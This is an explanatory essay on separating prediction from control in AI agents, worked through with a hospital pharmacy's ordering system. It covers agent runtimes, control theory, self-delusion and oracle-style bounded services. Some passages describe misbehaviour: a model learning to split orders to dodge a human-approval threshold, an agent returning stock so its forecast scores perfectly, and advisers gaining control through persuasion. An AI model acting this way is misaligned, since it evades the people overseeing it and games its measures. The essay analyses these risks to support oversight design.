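# Separating prediction from control in AI agents: effects on capability, robustness and human oversight

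## Where an AI agent's decisions are made

An AI agent is a computer system that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running programs, sending messages or placing orders, and adjusting to the results. Most current agents are built around a large language model, a network that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict what text comes next. A prediction changes nothing by itself, so something has to pick an action, check that it is authorised, carry it out and stop at the right moment. Designers can leave those jobs to people, write them into ordinary software around the model, or train the model to do them. This choice affects how capable the agent is, how it handles unexpected situations and where a person can step in.

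"Control" has its engineering meaning in this subject: the steering of a process towards a target. Consider the stockroom of a hospital pharmacy. An estimate that the wards will use 400 vials of an antibiotic next week is a prediction. Deciding how many vials to order is control. Feedback is the count of what remains on the shelf, which goes into the next decision. A standard rule from inventory theory, the base-stock rule, joins the three:

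order = max(target − stock on the shelf and on its way, 0)

The pharmacy uses the forecast to set the target. If the target is 600 vials, with 250 on the shelf and 100 on their way, the pharmacy orders 250. If the wards then use 80 more vials than forecast, the next count will be 80 lower than it would have been, and the next order 80 higher. The rule makes up the shortfall even if nobody learns why the forecast was wrong.

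### From predicting text to taking actions

A language model only produces text, so developers surround it with software that acts on the text. That software is the runtime, which other writers call a harness, a scaffold or a wrapper. Most agents follow a pattern that Yao, Zhao and colleagues described in *ReAct* (2022). Without changing the weights of the language model PaLM-540B, they showed it a few worked examples in which a person had written out a thought, an action and the observation that followed. The model continued in the same format. For question answering, it had three actions: search for a Wikipedia page, look up a phrase on the page, or finish with an answer. The software ran each search, added the result to the text and called the model again.

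In ReAct, the agent picks an action *a* given a context *c*, the record of everything it has observed and done so far. ReAct enlarges the set of possible actions from A to A ∪ L, where L is the space of language. An action from L, called a "thought", changes the context but not the outside world, so it can influence only the agent's next step.

Yao and colleagues credited the interleaved thoughts with much of the benefit. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several lookups, adding thoughts to actions raised the score from 25.7 to 27.4, and the gains were larger in a text-based household game. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes this explanation, reporting that models in the same game did as well or better when the guidance in the examples was weak or irrelevant. This dispute over what the written thoughts contribute doesn't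 affect the cycle of action and observation, which production systems still use.

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. With a pharmacy in place of a code base, it would run like this:

1. The runtime builds the model's input out of instructions, descriptions of the available tools, a statement of what the agent may do, and the user's request.
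2. The model emits either a plain message or a tool call, a piece of structured text that names a tool and its settings, such as an order tool, a medicine and a quantity.
3. The runtime reads the call and executes it. This is the step that contacts the wholesaler.
4. The runtime appends the result to the input and queries the model again.
5. The loop ends when the model sends a plain message with no tool call in it.

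The model in Codex retains nothing between queries, so the runtime resends the whole history each time. Once the history passes a length threshold, the runtime replaces it with a shorter version. Bolin reports that this version used to be a written summary and now includes an encrypted item that preserves the model's "latent understanding" of the conversation. Humans cannot read that item, even though it is stored outside the model.

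The decision to stop is also shared between the model and the surrounding software. According to *How the agent loop works*, Anthropic's guide to its toolkit for building agents, the loop ends when the model stops calling tools, or earlier if it reaches a cap on turns or spending. Neither cap is on by default. Yao and colleagues had also combined the two, giving the model a finish action and setting an outside limit of five or seven steps. An outside limit is useful because one frequent failure in their experiments was a model that kept repeating its earlier thoughts and actions and could not stop doing so.

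### The control functions and who performs them

Control functions are the jobs that decide what a system does next: setting goals, granting permissions, choosing actions, keeping memory, checking results, retrying and recovering, and stopping. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) locates these jobs by dividing an agent into four parts, S = (M, H, E, U): the model, the harness, the environment, and the user or institution that delegates authority. A test score describes the whole of S, because changing the harness can change the outcome even when the model stays the same.

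According to *What makes a harness a harness* (De Macedo, 2026), a runtime counts as a harness only if at least one of its controls works whether or not the model obeys. Code that rejects any order above €5,000 is such a control, but a prompt asking the model to spend no more than that is not, because it relies on the model to comply. Codex combines the two approaches, describing permissions to the model in text and enforcing them with a sandbox. The sandbox covers only Codex's own command tool, so tools from other suppliers need their own protections.

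*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (Weinreb and Sainburg, 2026) treats the location of control functions as the main variable in agent design. Control is external ("exogenous") when people or the runtime perform it, and internal ("endogenous") when the model performs it using what it has learned. The paper distinguishes three designs. In a bounded service, the model forecasts, plans, checks or advises, while people keep the authority to act. In a Cartesian agent, the model acts through a separate runtime, and the two exchange text or structured messages. In an integrated agent, the model has learned most of the control functions and performs them internally.

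| Control function | Bounded service | Cartesian agent | Integrated agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting goals | People | People, through the prompt | People, mostly through the training objective |
| Granting permissions | People and institutions | Runtime, under rules that people write | Any limits that remain outside the model |
| Choosing actions | People, on the model's advice | Model, from the tools on offer | Model |
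| Keeping memory | People and their records | Runtime, which feeds it back as text | Model, in its internal state |
| Checking results | People, sometimes with a model's help | Runtime tests or a human reviewer | Largely the model |
| Retrying and recovering | People | Runtime rules, with the model's next attempt | Model |
| Stopping | People | Model, within the runtime's limits | Model |

The entries for goals and permissions in the last column are the least settled. Weinreb and Sainburg's general definition of internal control covers every function on the list, but the examples in their glossary are choosing between options, updating memory, recovering and stopping, which include neither goals nor permissions. It is hard to see how permission could become completely internal, since a wholesaler, for example, can refuse credit to a hospital regardless of what the hospital's ordering system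 has learned.

Real systems also combine features from different columns, and Weinreb and Sainburg describe the designs as regions of a continuous space. Eslami and Yu (2026) take a similar view from control engineering in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*. They define agency as authority over parts of the control system during operation, and grade it in five levels, from a fixed control law to a system that composes its own control architecture and objectives as it runs. More authority brings new behaviour that engineers have to handle, such as delays caused by decision-making and switches between strategies that the system triggers on its own.

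### What moving control inward buys and costs

Weinreb and Sainburg's central claim is that moving control into the model increases autonomy and robustness but means losing external choke points, the places where a person or a separate program can observe or block what the system does. They argue that anything the model takes into account must reach it from the runtime as text, so someone must first have worked out which facts matter and how to write them down. A small change in the format of a tool description can then change behaviour even though the task is the same. They expect a system that learns control from the consequences of its own actions, as brains do, to depend less on such details and to have better intervention calibration, meaning that its actions and its confidence match what happens when it acts.

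Moving the decision to stop from the runtime into the model's weights also makes it harder to oversee. A stopping rule in the runtime is a line of code that an auditor can read and an operator can change. If the stopping behavior is learned instead, there is no such line, and auditors have to run the model under many conditions to find out when it stops.

The paper makes a conceptual argument and contains no experiments. Its claim that internal control leaves fewer places to intervene follows almost from the definition, at least until someone builds new limits around the integrated system. Its claim that internal control makes agents more robust needs empirical evidence, and Weinreb and Sainburg acknowledge this by naming results that would weaken their case. If Cartesian agents could handle long tasks and disturbances without being sensitive to the details of their runtimes, there would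 be less reason to move control inward. If audits of integrated agents kept up with their growing autonomy, moving control inward would weaken oversight less. They expect control to move inward unless people deliberately resist it, because training keeps replacing what programmers used to write by hand.

### One pharmacy, three designs

The hospital pharmacy can take each of the three forms. As a bounded service, a program forecasts demand and a pharmacist reads the forecast and places the order. Research on medicine supply already takes a similar approach. *A Service-Constrained Two-Stage Stochastic Programming Framework for Hospital Pharmacy Medication Supply* tests a decision-support method on 13 medicines from a public hospital in Chile, over 156 monthly decisions, with a requirement to meet demand at a 95% or 99% service level. It starts from the premise that the model with the best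 statistical fit may not lead to the best order, which is a practical example of the difference between prediction and control. *Predicting drug shortages using pharmacy data and machine learning* forecasts supply shortages for Canadian pharmacies. Its forecasts were weakest on the severity of the largest shortages, which a pharmacist who keeps the final decision can allow for.

A language model set up as a Cartesian agent places the orders itself through an ordering tool. The runtime rejects any order over a spending limit and holds unusual ones until a pharmacist approves them. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system for simulated shops, without the spending limit. In each period, the runtime sends the model the stock level, the demand history and the order recommended by a base-stock formula. The model returns a quantity with its reasons.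 It can also write a short memo, for example that demand has doubled, which the runtime adds to the next period's input.

One study compared two ways of dividing stock ordering between a language model (Gemini 3 Flash) and a formula, a rare direct test of which should make the final decision. In one arrangement the model estimated demand and the formula set the order. In the other the formula recommended an order and the model made the final choice. The score was profit as a share of what a shop would earn by meeting all demand with no stock left over. When delivery times were fixed, the score was higher with the formula in charge of the order. When deliveries were erratic and one order in four never arrived, the score was 0.385 with the model in charge and 0.218 with the formula in charge. The model could infer from the stock figures that an order had been lost, which the formula had no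 way to detect.

A classroom experiment with 69 participants varied whether people or the model made the final ordering decisions. Participants who saw the model's advice and set each order themselves scored 0.534 on average. When the model set the orders and participants could only offer guidance every four periods, the average was 0.464. Baek and colleagues caution that stronger models or better ways for people to give guidance could narrow or reverse that gap.

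In the integrated version of the pharmacy's agent, a single system has learned the whole job, including the ordering policy, from the results of past orders. It keeps its own memory of what the wards use and which suppliers run late. The nearest working counterpart is in retail. *DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network that by October 2025 managed replenishment for all the products Alibaba itself sells on Tmall, its shopping platform, covering more than a million combinations of product and warehouse. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls it "the clearest public case" of a learned policy running an entire replenishment operation. The network replaced a mix of older learned policies and systems that forecast demand first and then computed an order. Compared with a simulation of those predecessors in April 2025, domestic products spent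 two fewer days in stock under the network and imported products one fewer, with no distinguishable change in how often they ran out.

Even so, only part of the control has moved into the network. The network has no memory of its own and receives the current stock and a product description each time. Staff set the business goals, which the system converts into weights on the reward used in training, and Alibaba aims to retrain the network about every six weeks. The base-stock rule also remains, since the network outputs a target and a fixed subtraction turns that target into an order. In the integrated pharmacy, which has its own memory, much more of the control is internal.

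### Two senses of "Cartesian", and the separate matter of training

The word "Cartesian" already had a use in agent foundations, the theoretical study of what agents are. Arbital's *Cartesian agent* defines one as an agent that is a separate system from its environment, receiving sensory information and sending motor commands across the boundary between them. Formal treatments often model the agent and environment as two separate machines. A "naturalistic" agent, such as a human being, is instead made of the same atoms as everything else, so a drug can alter its thinking and a blow to the head can end it.

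Weinreb and Sainburg divide the agent itself into a model and its runtime. The two senses can lead to different classifications of the same system. The Tmall policy is nominally a Cartesian agent in Arbital's sense, since it receives stock figures and sends out orders across a clean boundary. In Weinreb and Sainburg's scheme, however, it leans towards the integrated design, because the network has learned to make the ordering decision.

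Weinreb and Sainburg distinguish Cartesian agents from integrated ones by what happens when the system runs, not by how the model was trained. An agent can therefore be of either kind whether its model learned from text or by reinforcement, through trial and reward. A model that has practised ordering through thousands of simulated months is still half of a Cartesian agent if the runtime holds its memory, its spending limit and its stopping rule. ReAct is an early example of training a model further without changing the loop around it. Yao and colleagues trained smaller models on 3,000 successful runs, after which one with 8 billion parameters did better than any prompting method they tried on one with 62 billion.

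Training can still shift control to the model without any change to the runtime. A model trained enough on the outcomes of its own tool calls learns which tool to use, when to give up and how to recover, so the runtime's rules for those decisions apply less often. It may also learn to exploit gaps in the rules that remain. If the pharmacy's runtime sends only orders above €5,000 to a pharmacist, a model rewarded for full shelves could learn to split a €9,000 order in two.

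## When prediction can be separated from control

A hospital that buys a forecasting program and leaves the ordering to a pharmacist assumes that developers can build a good forecaster without knowing how the pharmacist will turn its forecasts into orders. Wrapping a runtime around a language model relies on a similar assumption. Control theory gives exact conditions under which separating prediction from control does not reduce performance. In practice, stockrooms and AI agents violate those conditions in several ways, and each violation affects the three designs differently.

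### The separation principle

The separation principle applies to systems with linear dynamics, Gaussian noise and quadratic cost (LQG). The next state is a weighted sum of the current state, the action and noise, and each measurement is a weighted sum of the state and noise. The noise follows a bell curve, and the cost grows with the square of each deviation from the target and of each action. The best controller for such a system uses the best estimate of the state as if it were the true state.

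In *Sub-optimality of the Separation Principle for Quadratic Control from Bilinear Observations*, Sattar, Choi and colleagues (2025) define the separation principle as a two-step procedure. First, a Kalman filter uses noisy measurements to produce an estimate of the state, x̂. Then a feedback rule, designed as if the state were directly visible, turns the estimate into an action, u = −K·x̂. K depends on the dynamics and the cost function, but not on the quality of the measurements. Engineers call treating the estimate as the true state "certainty equivalence".

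The proof in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) rewrites the expected cost as a constant plus a squared term. The constant contains everything the controller cannot influence, including the estimation error, and the squared term is zero when u = −K·x̂. The proof only works if the controller cannot influence the estimation error. Georgiou and Lindquist (2011), in *The Separation Principle in Stochastic Control, Redux*, point out that early authors often assumed this without proving it. This gap causes difficulty in continuous time, but it does not arise in the usual step-by-step formulation, such as weekly ordering.

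### One week's order, worked through

Suppose a pharmacy's stock next week equals its current stock plus its order minus demand. The system is linear because the pharmacy can return vials (a negative order) and carry unfilled requests over to the next week (negative stock). Deliveries arrive immediately. Forecast demand for the week is 400 vials, with a standard deviation of 50, and the pharmacy wants 200 left at the end. Its penalty is (end stock − 200)² + 0.25 × order².

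1. The records suggest a stock of 270, with a variance of 900. A quick count gives 245, with a variance of 225. The filter gives the count a weight of 900 / (900 + 225) = 0.8, so the estimate is 270 + 0.8 × (245 − 270) = 250. The variance falls to 180.
2. With 250 on the shelf and 400 going out, the expected miss is 350 − order. The order that minimises (350 − order)² + 0.25 × order² is 350 / 1.25 = 280.
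3. The expected penalty is 70² + 0.25 × 280² = 24,500, plus 180 for the uncertain count and 2,500 for the uncertain demand, or 27,180 in all.

If the pharmacist knew for certain that the shelf held 250 vials, the best order would still be 280 and the expected penalty would be 27,000. A less accurate count raises the expected penalty without changing the best order.

The order doesn't affect how accurately the pharmacist will know the stock next week either, because its size is recorded and it shifts the real and estimated stock by the same amount. Whether the pharmacy orders nothing or a thousand vials, the variance before the next count is 180 + 2,500 = 2,680, and an equally accurate count reduces it to about 208. Planning several weeks ahead changes the fraction of the gap that the pharmacy should fill and adds a term for later demand, but neither depends on the count's accuracy.

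Here the bounded service and the Cartesian agent lose nothing by separating prediction from control. One supplier could build the estimator and another the ordering rule, and the estimator would only have to pass one number to the rule. A system trained end to end could at best learn the same rule. The conclusion is weaker when costs are not quadratic. If a missing vial does more harm than a spare one, the best order depends on the spread of the forecast as well as its centre, so the forecaster has to pass on a whole distribution.

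### When an order also buys information

Real shops run out of stock, and many never record the customers who leave without buying. The seller then observes only sales, which *Thompson Sampling for Repeated Newsvendor* (2025) writes as min(demand, order). If sales equal the stock, demand could be that figure or anything higher. Statisticians call such data "censored". In this case, ordering more reveals more about demand, which could not happen in the worked example.

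A small example shows the value of stocking extra to learn about demand. Suppose the wards need either 400 vials every week or 500 every week, and the pharmacist puts the odds at three to one in favour of 400. Each vial left over at the end of a week expires and costs €1, and each missing vial costs €2. For the coming week alone, the best stock is 400, with an expected cost of 0.25 × 100 × €2 = €50. But the pharmacy will then sell 400 vials in either case, so the pharmacist learns nothing and faces the same expected cost the week after. Stocking 401 raises the first week's expected cost to €50.25, but whether the last vial sells shows the pharmacist how many the wards need, so the second week costs nothing. The extra vial therefore cuts the expected two-week cost from €100 to €50.25. With a smoother distribution of demand, one extra vial would reveal much less, and the pharmacist would have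 to pay more to learn as much.

In 1960–61, the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum used the term dual control to describe how a controller has to both steer a system and probe it. According to *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2015), controllers that rely on certainty equivalence do not explore, so they learn only from actions they take for other reasons.

Yaakov Bar-Shalom and Edison Tse later gave a formal condition for when probing has no value. Corva (2026) explains in *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* that a control has no dual effect if past actions cannot change the uncertainty that remains after each measurement. This condition is easy to violate. In one of Corva's examples, the dynamics are linear and the noise is Gaussian, but the sensor gets worse as the state grows. Leaving the state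 at 0 yields 0.55 nats of information (a nat is about 1.44 bits), while moving it to 2 yields 0.17 nats.

Bar-Shalom and Tse also argued the converse, that certainty equivalence is optimal only if there is no dual effect. Milan Derpich and Serdar Yüksel found an error in that argument and gave a counterexample. Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson (2026), in *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*, examine the relationship between the two with the model y = θu + e, where θ is unknown, u is the input and e is noise with variance 1. An input of 0 gives no information about θ. If the variance of θ starts at 1, an input of 1 reduces it to 0.5 and an input of 3 reduces it to 0.1. Certainty equivalence can still give the best single decision if expected future costs are the same whichever input the controller picks. Finding that actions affect knowledge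 is therefore not enough to show that separation worsens performance.

Separating prediction from control can make control much worse, though. Sattar and colleagues studied systems in which the input changes how the sensor responds to the state. The standard controller remains optimal at the last step, when there are no later decisions that learning could improve. One step earlier, it can be worse than any nearby choice, because the input that looks best for steering cancels the sensor's signal.

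For inventories, *On the Hardness of Inventory Management with Censored Demand Data* (2017) cites a 1999 result by Martin Lariviere and Evan Porteus that, for one family of demand distributions, it is worth stocking more in order to learn about demand. When unsold goods can be carried over, the best stock level may be higher or lower. The same work reports that failing to see lost sales costs about ten times as much as failing to plan for learning, and advises managers to focus on measuring lost sales. A hospital can readily do this because wards submit requests and the pharmacy can log the ones it cannot fill. With those requests logged, the demand data are no longer censored, which removes this reason for joining prediction to control.

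Without such a log, a bounded service can't learn about demand that past orders were too small to reveal. *What is the Value of Censored Data?* (2026) notes that retailers often choose a stocking policy from old sales records and then keep it fairly stable, and that reading those records as demand ignores the effect of past stock levels. A larger model trained on the same records would not recover the demand they missed. The forecaster can still flag that nobody has tested demand above 400 and leave the pharmacist to decide whether to experiment. For a Cartesian agent, the runtime can supply the missing context. The feedback defined in *In-Context Learning for Data-Driven Censored Inventory Control* (2026) pairs each sales figure with a flag for whether demand exceeded stock. An integrated agent could learn to over-order to gain information, but only if its training rewards results over enough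 weeks for the experiment to be worthwhile. None of these theorems establishes whether a language model in charge of ordering would experiment in this way. The model that inferred lost deliveries in Baek and colleagues' trial was doing estimation, making good use of data it already had.

### Two controllers with different information

All of these cases have a single decision-maker who remembers every past measurement and action. In 1968 Hans Witsenhausen kept the linear dynamics, Gaussian noise and quadratic cost but divided the decisions between two controllers. In a pharmacy, these might be a day clerk and a night clerk who cannot talk to each other. The day clerk knows exactly how far the stock is from its target and can correct it, but the correction adds to the cost. The night clerk sees only a noisy count of the resulting stock and then makes a second correction, which adds nothing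 to the cost.

A single clerk could do no better than a linear rule, such as "correct 80% of the gap". With two clerks, it can be better for the day clerk to move the stock to the nearest of a few agreed levels, such as whole cartons, because the night clerk can then identify the level from a blurred count. The day clerk's correction changes the stock and also makes it easier to estimate. A designer who worked on estimation and correction separately would miss this second effect.

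*The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (Lu and Li, 2026) shows exactly when this matters. The penalty for the first correction is k² times its square, and σ is the spread of the initial stock relative to the noise in the count. If σ is at most ½, linear rules are best for any k. For larger σ, every optimal first rule is nonlinear when k is below a threshold that rises towards 2 as σ grows. Witsenhausen's classic case has σ = 5 and k = 0.2, far below the threshold of about 1.98 that the formula gives. Lu and Li also proved that in the nonlinear region no function from a very broad "tame" class, which includes all polynomials, matches the optimal rule exactly, though approximations may come close.

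A Cartesian agent also has two parts that make decisions. If the runtime replaces a long history with a shorter version, as Codex does, or enforces a limit that the prompt leaves out, the model and the runtime act on different information. Designing each part well on its own may then not produce the best pair. A forecasting service and a pharmacist also have different information, but unlike Witsenhausen's clerks, they can communicate directly. An integrated agent avoids the problem to the extent that it has one memory. It is unclear how much this problem hurts the performance of language models, since Witsenhausen's problem consists of two numerical decisions and an agent's parts exchange thousands of words.

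### Observing an order and placing one

A different problem arises when a model learns to control by predicting what an expert would do. Suppose a hospital trains a model on a pharmacist's order log. The infection-control team used to phone the pharmacist about outbreaks, but the log doesn't include those calls. Outbreaks affect one month in ten. The pharmacist placed a large order in 90% of weeks during outbreak months and in 10% of weeks during other months.

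As a passive predictor, the model can use the pharmacist's orders to infer what the pharmacist knew. A large order in the first week of a month raises its estimated probability of an outbreak from 10% to 50%, and a second raises it to 90%. This inference is sound because the pharmacist had a reason for each order.

Now the hospital lets the model place the orders by sampling from its own predictions. In the first week it has an 18% chance of choosing a large order, and nobody has phoned. If it then reads its own order the way it would read the pharmacist's, the same arithmetic applies:

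| The model's own orders so far | Chance of an outbreak, if orders count as evidence | Chance that the next order is large | Correct chance of an outbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 18% | 10% |
| One large | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| Two large | 90% | 82% | 10% |

The last column leaves out what the pharmacy learns from demand, which would normally correct the error, though slowly. Suppose that an ordinary week's demand is four times as likely without an outbreak as with one. After one large order and one ordinary week, the correct probability of an outbreak is 2.7%, but the model that treats its own order as evidence still puts it at 20%, up from 10% at the start.

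Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call this self-delusion. If θ is the hidden fact, a the action and o what happens next, someone who watches an expert act should update on both the action and the outcome, so that P(θ | a, o) is proportional to P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a). An agent that chose the action without knowing θ should leave out P(a | θ), so that P(θ | do(a), o) is proportional to P(θ) · P(o | θ, a), where do(a) marks an action the agent itself has set. It can learn from the effects of its actions but not from the fact that it took them. The Kalman filter in the worked example follows this rule, since it adds the order to the stock and infers nothing from the order's size.

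Ortega and colleagues illustrate the difference with a choice among five slot machines, one of which pays out more often than the rest. A model imitated an expert who usually picked the best machine. When the model treated its own past choices as evidence, it settled on a wrong machine in two of three 20-round runs. When it treated them as interventions, it ended up mostly choosing the best machine in all three runs. Six short runs are too few to measure how common this failure is.

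The remedy is a different training procedure, which Ortega and colleagues call counterfactual teaching. The learner predicts the expert's action, then samples its own action, which goes into the history. The expert, who knows θ, reveals what they would have done at that point. The lower the probability the learner gave that action, the larger its penalty. The learner still trains its predictions of observations on what actually happened.

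Counterfactual teaching needs an expert who is present during training. A stored log cannot replace the expert, because it stops being a valid continuation as soon as the learner's action differs from the recorded one. More data does not help, and Ortega and colleagues left learning from logs alone as an open problem. An easier solution, when possible, is to show the model the hidden fact. If the hospital records the infection-control team's calls and shows them to the model, conditioning on an order and intervening on it give the same predictions.

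A network that is correct as a bounded service can therefore be wrong as a controller. The orders are evidence of what the pharmacist knows only while the pharmacist places them. Once the hospital connects the model's output to the wholesaler, they stop being evidence, even though the network's weights haven't changed. In a Cartesian agent, the runtime can label which parts of the history came from the model, but the label is useful only if the model has learned that its own actions mean something different from an expert's. An integrated agent that learns from the results of its own orders gets the right kind of feedback from the start.

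For a language model, each word it generates is an action and each word from the user is an observation. Ordinary pretraining on human text does not teach the difference, so a model may treat its own earlier mistake as information about the world, an error called self-delusion. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be small when the conversation reveals the hidden facts clearly and large when it is ambiguous. Developers now also train models on their own outputs, and *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* predicts that this will reduce miscalibration without removing it. The theory does not determine how much self-delusion remains after that training. Self-delusion is also distinct from the accumulation of small errors over a long task, since it persists even in a model that predicts the expert perfectly.

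### Whether a capable agent must contain a predictive model

A system can forecast without controlling anything, but control is harder to achieve without prediction, at least for agents that can pursue many goals. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that the behaviour of any such agent encodes a predictive model of its environment, and that an outsider can recover this model by giving the agent different goals and observing its first action for each.

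Suppose an auditor wants to know what an ordering agent has learned about a wholesaler that delivers late with probability p. The auditor has the agent choose between two goals, one met if at most k of the next n orders arrive late and the other if more than k do. The agent's first action commits it to one goal, and a competent agent picks the one that is more likely to be met. The auditor varies k to find the value at which the agent switches goals, and dividing that value by n gives an estimate of p.

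The theorem makes the following assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states, the agent can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities do not change over time.
- The agent sees the full state and has at least two actions. Its choices are not random.
- For every goal made up of at most n steps, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible.

The error in each recovered probability P is then at most √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))). If the wholesaler is late 20% of the time and δ is 0.1, the bound is 0.19 for goals of 11 steps and 0.06 for goals of 101 steps. The bound is much less informative for rare events. For a delay that happens 1% of the time, it is 0.015 at 101 steps, which is larger than the probability. An agent could therefore meet every assumption and have learned nothing about the rare shortage that a hospital most needs to anticipate.

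Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, which violates the third assumption. The recovered model was still fairly accurate on average, and its error was smaller for agents that could handle longer goals, shrinking at about the rate the theorem predicts.

The assumption of full visibility seriously limits how well the result applies to real agents. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes this assumption and also allows random choices, provided that δ is below ½. However, the goals refer to the true state of the world, which the agent may never see, so it can achieve a goal without being able to tell. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, it can be optimal without knowing the underlying world.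 Cifuentes adds that rewarding speed might also make the result false.

The theorem does not apply to some controllers. Richens and colleagues proved that an agent that optimizes only for the immediate result of its next action need not contain any recoverable model. The base-stock rule pursues a single goal and has no model of the wards. Alibaba's replenishment network was trained for one family of business objectives, which covers far fewer goals than the theorem requires.

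The result means that developers of a broadly competent integrated agent cannot avoid learned prediction by training actions directly. It also means that auditors can look for the predictions such an agent has learned. However, the method for recovering predictions starts from known goals, so it suits an agent that accepts goals as instructions, and it does not reveal goals that training has instilled. In a Cartesian agent, the theorem applies to the combined behaviour of model and runtime, and the predictive information could be in the model, the runtime or a forecasting tool that the runtime calls. The theorem does not apply to a bounded service because such a service takes no actions.

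The theorem does not cover language models either. Their environments are open-ended and change over time, and the models would need to be guaranteed to succeed across a broad family of goals. The theorem shows that an agent's behaviour contains the information, but not whether the agent uses it to plan.

### Predicting an outcome by fixing it

If an agent can influence what it predicts, accurate predictions no longer show that it has understood anything. Csaky's working draft *Prediction and Empowerment* (2026) distinguishes two ways of predicting perfectly. An agent can identify the hidden facts that determine the outcome, or overwrite the outcome so that those facts no longer matter.

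Suppose a hospital scores its ordering system on how well it predicts the number of vials in stock on Friday evening. The wards follow one of sixteen equally likely patterns of use, so the pattern carries 4 bits of hidden information. The system can work out which pattern applies, or it can return every remaining vial to the wholesaler on Friday afternoon and predict zero. The second strategy earns a perfect score and requires no knowledge of the wards.

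Csaky's theorem puts a lower limit on how much a perfect predictor must have learned about a hidden pattern. Let Q be the pattern, V the final outcome and M everything the agent retains. If M predicts V perfectly, then I(Q; M) ≥ I(Q; V), where I measures shared information in bits. If Friday's stock still differs for each of the sixteen patterns, the agent's memory must hold all 4 bits. Clearing the shelf makes I(Q; V) zero, so the agent can predict the stock with an empty memory.

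Csaky then computed the best strategy for several objectives in small artificial worlds with 4 hidden bits. For an agent minimising its error in predicting the final state, the best strategy was to overwrite that state. This agent succeeded 6.2% of the time on a later task that depended on the hidden bits, the same rate as guessing among 16 possibilities. An agent rewarded for closing the gaps in what it could sense and control succeeded every time. Because Csaky worked out every case exactly, poor optimisation cannot explain the failure. But the worlds were designed so that the objectives would favour different strategies, so the result shows that a prediction score can reward overwriting the state, but not how often training would lead an agent to do so.

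Overwriting requires the power to act, which a bounded service lacks, although its forecasts can still change what people do. In a Cartesian agent, the runtime's permissions limit how much the agent can overwrite. For example, an ordering tool that cannot make returns cannot use the Friday trick. The risk is greatest for an integrated agent that is rewarded for accurately predicting something it also controls. Csaky suggests telling the two strategies apart by restricting the agent's actions. At the pharmacy, staff could block returns for a few weeks and check whether the forecasts stay accurate.

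Csaky gives the example of a language agent that makes a user's later answer predictable by forcing the user into a narrow protocol, without working out what the user wants. The proofs cover finite worlds over a fixed number of steps. Applying the approach to a large model would require learned estimates of what the agent knows and controls. Someone would also have to decide which hidden facts the agent should identify, and Csaky treats that choice as a question of values that the mathematics cannot answer.

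## Bounded services: AI that predicts while people act

The designers of a bounded service keep the authority to act with people by giving the system no direct way to act, so the pharmacy's forecaster has no login for the wholesaler. They also try to withhold lasting goals and persistence. Training should give the forecaster no preference for full shelves over empty ones, and nothing should carry over between queries that would let it pursue a plan for weeks. A forecaster with no login can still have goals. If a developer rewarded it for full shelves, its forecasts would tend to run high, and a pharmacist who trusted them would order too much.

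In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues describe agency as a combination of affordances (the actions open to a system), goal-directedness and intelligence. Each comes in degrees, and they argue that removing any one substantially reduces the risk. A bounded service keeps the intelligence and limits the other two. In *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI*, Weinreb and Sainburg list planning, verification, synthesis and monitoring as suitable work for such a service. They add that the service can still gain control over decisions through persuasion, poorly calibrated advice or overreliance.

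### Oracles, services and advisers

An oracle AI, the subject of *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012), acts on the world only by answering questions. A single system may do all the predicting and planning, while people keep the authority to act and control what information leaves the system. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes work on oracles as an attempt to contain a superintelligence that is already fully formed. If that superintelligence has goals of its own, safety depends on the containment and on the judgement of whoever reads the answers.

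*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes comprehensive AI services (CAIS), a model in which many systems divide up tasks, including the development of new services. The collection is general, even if no single system is. Drexler's slides for *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019) summarize this as "The 'C' in CAIS does the work of 'G' in AGI", where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. A service can have broad knowledge and a narrow task, such as a translation system that draws on facts about the whole world. Planning is also divided into parts, and people set the goals and make the strategic decisions.

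Some of Drexler's services are not bounded services in the sense used here, because Drexler counts agents among the products that can provide a service. For example, a program that spends a fixed budget on antibiotics for one week could be a service in Drexler's sense. Its task limits what it does, but it still acts. Drexler also leaves open under what conditions a collection of services would avoid behaving like an agent.

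A finer division separates an agent's goals, its knowledge of the situation, its planning and its means of carrying plans out. If a pharmacist describes the stockroom to a chatbot and asks for an ordering plan, the chatbot supplies only the planning. If the chatbot reads the stock records itself, it also supplies knowledge of the situation. In both cases the pharmacist sets the goal and places the order. People can clearly plan for goals they do not have. For example, a pharmacist can work out how a thief would reach the controlled drugs without wanting to steal them. It is less clear that developers can train a strong general planner without also giving it goals that distort its plans.

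| Proposal | Prediction | Planning | Authority to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle AI | The oracle | The oracle, in reply to questions | People, who also maintain the containment |
| Comprehensive AI services | Many specialised services | Services that each handle part of a task | People for strategic decisions, some services within their tasks |
| Planning adviser | The adviser or the person | The adviser | The person |
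| Scientist AI | The Predictor | People or separate code | People, or separate code behind a guardrail |

### How the Scientist AI would learn to predict

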